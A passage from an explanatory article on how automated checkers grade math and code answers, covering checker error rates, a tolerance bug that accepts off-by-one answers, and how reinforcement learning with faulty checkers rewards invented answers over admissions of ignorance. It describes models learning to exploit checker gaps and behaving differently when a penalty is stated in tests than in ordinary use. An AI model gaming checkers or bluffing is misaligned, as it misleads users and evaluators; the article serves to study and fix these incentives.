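| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The first four columns are collections of mathematics problems. VERL, which mostly compares text, had the lowest average recall. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° when the reference was π/4. Another was *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, where the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from *n*.

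*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers on mathematics have precision of at least 0.99 and average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. It also cites an audit in which 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

A checker's precision depends partly on how many of the answers are right, so high precision alone doesn't show that few wrong answers pass. A checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.93 accepts about 0.9% of wrong answers if half of all answers are right, but about 8.5% if 90% are right. Measuring the share of wrong answers accepted is more informative. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

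This evidence limits the claim that benchmarks commonly reward confabulation. A model that invents a list of eigenvalues with the right trace gets no credit if the checker compares the whole list with the true one, as Agarwal and colleagues' checker did. Wrong work passes more often when the check covers less of the task, as with weak software tests or proofs graded only by their final answer.

### Off-by-one answers above 10,000

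Even a comparison with the right reference can accept wrong answers if its tolerance is too loose. One of Xin's four checkers first compares the texts, then the numbers, and then uses algebra software. In the numerical step it accepts an answer *x* for a reference *y* if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*y*|

This rule lets the checker accept 0.33333 for 1/3. But if the answer is one too high, the left side is 1, and the condition becomes *y* ≥ 10,000 for positive *y*. The checker should therefore reject 10,000 when the reference is 9,999 and accept 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin found this pattern, with the checker rejecting all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepting all 206 with larger references. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

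The range of accepted errors grows with the reference answer. For 4783 × 6291 = 30,089,853, the tolerance is about 3,009, so 6,016 wrong whole numbers pass. They include 30,090,033, the false product that also passes casting out nines. The tolerance is still far too small to accept most errors of around 1%, the average error in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products. A checker can avoid accepting wrong whole numbers by comparing them exactly and allowing a tolerance only when the problem calls for a rounded answer.

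### Language models as checkers

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule for converting units, but it may also accept answers that a rule-based checker would reject. In the MATH-500 comparison in *Checking the Checkers*, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, a higher rejection rate than the rule-based checker's. Not all model-based checkers are lenient. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

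Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker. Their hybrid accepts whatever the rule-based checker accepts and asks a language model about the rest. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics collections for the rules, the results were:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules | 0.988 | 0.877 |
| Small general model (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.948 | 0.721 |
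| Rules, then small general model | 0.954 | 0.903 |
| Model trained as a checker | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| Rules, then trained model | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Adding the trained model cut the share of correct answers rejected from 12.3% to 2.4%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. That is a good trade for most purposes, but the extra false acceptances would matter more on a test where nearly every answer is wrong.

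Some model-based checkers have no reference answer and must judge a solution by reading it, which leaves them most directly exposed to plausible errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which such a checker passed 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's. A pass rate measured on crude mistakes can therefore badly underestimate how often more convincing ones will pass.

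### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers also use these checkers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a group of responses to a problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO, a common method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

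Suppose a model can't solve a problem and writes eight responses. One contains an invented answer that the checker wrongly accepts, and the other seven are rejected guesses or admissions of ignorance. If an accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted response a value of +2.65 and every other response −0.38. Training therefore favors the invented answer and discourages the admissions as strongly as the rejected guesses. If the checker had rejected all eight, their rewards would have been equal and the problem would have had no effect on training.

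The expected reward also favors guessing over admitting ignorance. By the earlier score formula, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* on average, where *q* is again the share of wrong answers that pass. An admission of ignorance earns 0. Even a model with no chance of finding the answer earns *q* on average by guessing, which is 0.45 per problem with a trace-only test that passes 45% of wrong lists. A complete check reduces *q* to zero, but a guess still earns *p* on average, which is more than 0 if the model has any chance of being right.

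In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if accepted answers score 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has a positive chance of being right and so an expected score above zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining, and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. They also note that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

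An experiment in the later *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows what this does to a method for reducing false answers. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions. With the method, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores give these results, with the share of wrong answers worked out from them:

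| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models, even though it removed between a third and two thirds of their wrong answers. This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage such methods, but it doesn't show how much of the models' tendency to guess came from those scores.

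*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument about grading alongside two explanations for false answers from other researchers. One is a proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. The other is that training on human ratings causes false answers, because people prefer responses that agree with them.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that credit for abstaining might not prevent. Models had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and models often chose wrongly despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. In an everyday version of the problem, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away, which would leave the car at home. A model that follows a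 familiar association in this way may be too confident in its answer to abstain. Hu and colleagues did not test different grading rules, and their results are compatible with the claim that grading encourages models to guess when they are unsure.

### How much checker error training tolerates

If *r* is again the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, a correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − *r* and a wrong one with probability *q*. If the errors are random, the learning signal is the difference, 1 − *r* − *q*. This difference is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500 and 0.50 for the language-model checker. A mathematical analysis cited in *Checking the Checkers* predicts that learning slows as the difference shrinks, stops at zero and reverses when it is negative.

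Some models come close to this prediction. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, which left a difference of only 0.2 between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the rewards reversed, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

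False acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In a code-writing experiment with a difference of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances, 16.0 when most were false rejections, and 20.8 when there were no errors. False rejections also do harm. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, replacing the rule-based checker with a hybrid one raised the model's average score from 55.0 to 57.3.

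The test most relevant to confabulation took its wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Some of this apparent tolerance may come from the models and benchmarks. Completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60%. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so it is unclear how well their results apply to other models.

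Results from checkers that make random errors are also a poor guide to incomplete checks. Random errors give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, while a trace test accepts exactly the wrong lists that have the right sum. If a model learns to produce answers with whatever property a faulty checker accepts, its reward can keep rising while its real accuracy stalls or collapses.

### Benchmarks that resist guessing

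A random guess among six options is right one time in six. An open question is harder to guess than that only if more than six answers remain after the model has used easily found properties to rule out the others. Suppose a model knows that a three-by-three matrix has trace 6 and that its eigenvalues are positive whole numbers. Only three lists of eigenvalues fit: {4, 1, 1}, {3, 2, 1} and {2, 2, 2}. If the trace were 60, 300 lists would fit. Designers should also avoid problems where an obvious special case gives the answer, as setting *a* = *b* = *c* does for the first of the two inequalities discussed earlier.

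When a checker requires a certificate, a lucky guess is not enough to pass. A model that guesses the eigenvalues {4, 1, 1} would also have to supply three independent eigenvectors. This requirement changes what the benchmark measures, because a model that finds the right eigenvalues by another method may fail to produce the eigenvectors. Requiring a certificate therefore works best when producing one is a normal part of solving the problem.

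Credit for abstaining, as in First Proof's third round, removes the advantage of a guess that is probably wrong. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, since a model can't adjust to a rule it hasn't been given. When they did so with these penalties, all four models in their experiment scored below zero without the consistency check, lower than if they had never answered.

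The effect of a penalty also depends on the checker, because invented answers that pass aren't penalized. If a model has no chance of being right, its expected score for guessing is *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*, where *q* is the share of wrong answers that pass and *L* is the penalty. With a penalty of 1, inventing an answer loses points on average if fewer than half of wrong answers pass. The trace test's assumed rate of 45% is just below that threshold. At the norm bound's rate of 85%, the penalty would have to be above 5.7 for inventing an answer to lose points on average.

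Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties have a practical drawback because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to abstain when the test instructions include a penalty and still guess in ordinary use. Testing it both with and without the stated penalty would reveal this.

Benchmark designers can publish how often their checker accepts answers known to be wrong. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports this rate for a checker of scientific computing tasks. The checker accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.38%) and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. Two of the three false acceptances were circuit values off by one unit but within the relative tolerance. With so few errors, the actual false acceptance rate could be as high as about 1.1%.

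The wrong answers in such an audit must be wrong. Adding 1 to a correct whole number guarantees a wrong answer, but a program that fails a stricter test may still be correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed a benchmark's original tests and failed stronger ones, and found that only 47.6% of the programs were wrong. The other failures had causes such as invalid inputs and stronger tests that rejected correct code. Earlier versions of the paper's criteria had put the share of wrong programs at 68.8% and then 59.9%.

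An audit of a checker should also include the kind of wrong answer that models give. For eigenvalues, that means incorrect lists whose sum equals the matrix's trace and, if possible, whose product equals its determinant. A checker that rejects every randomly altered list may still accept these.
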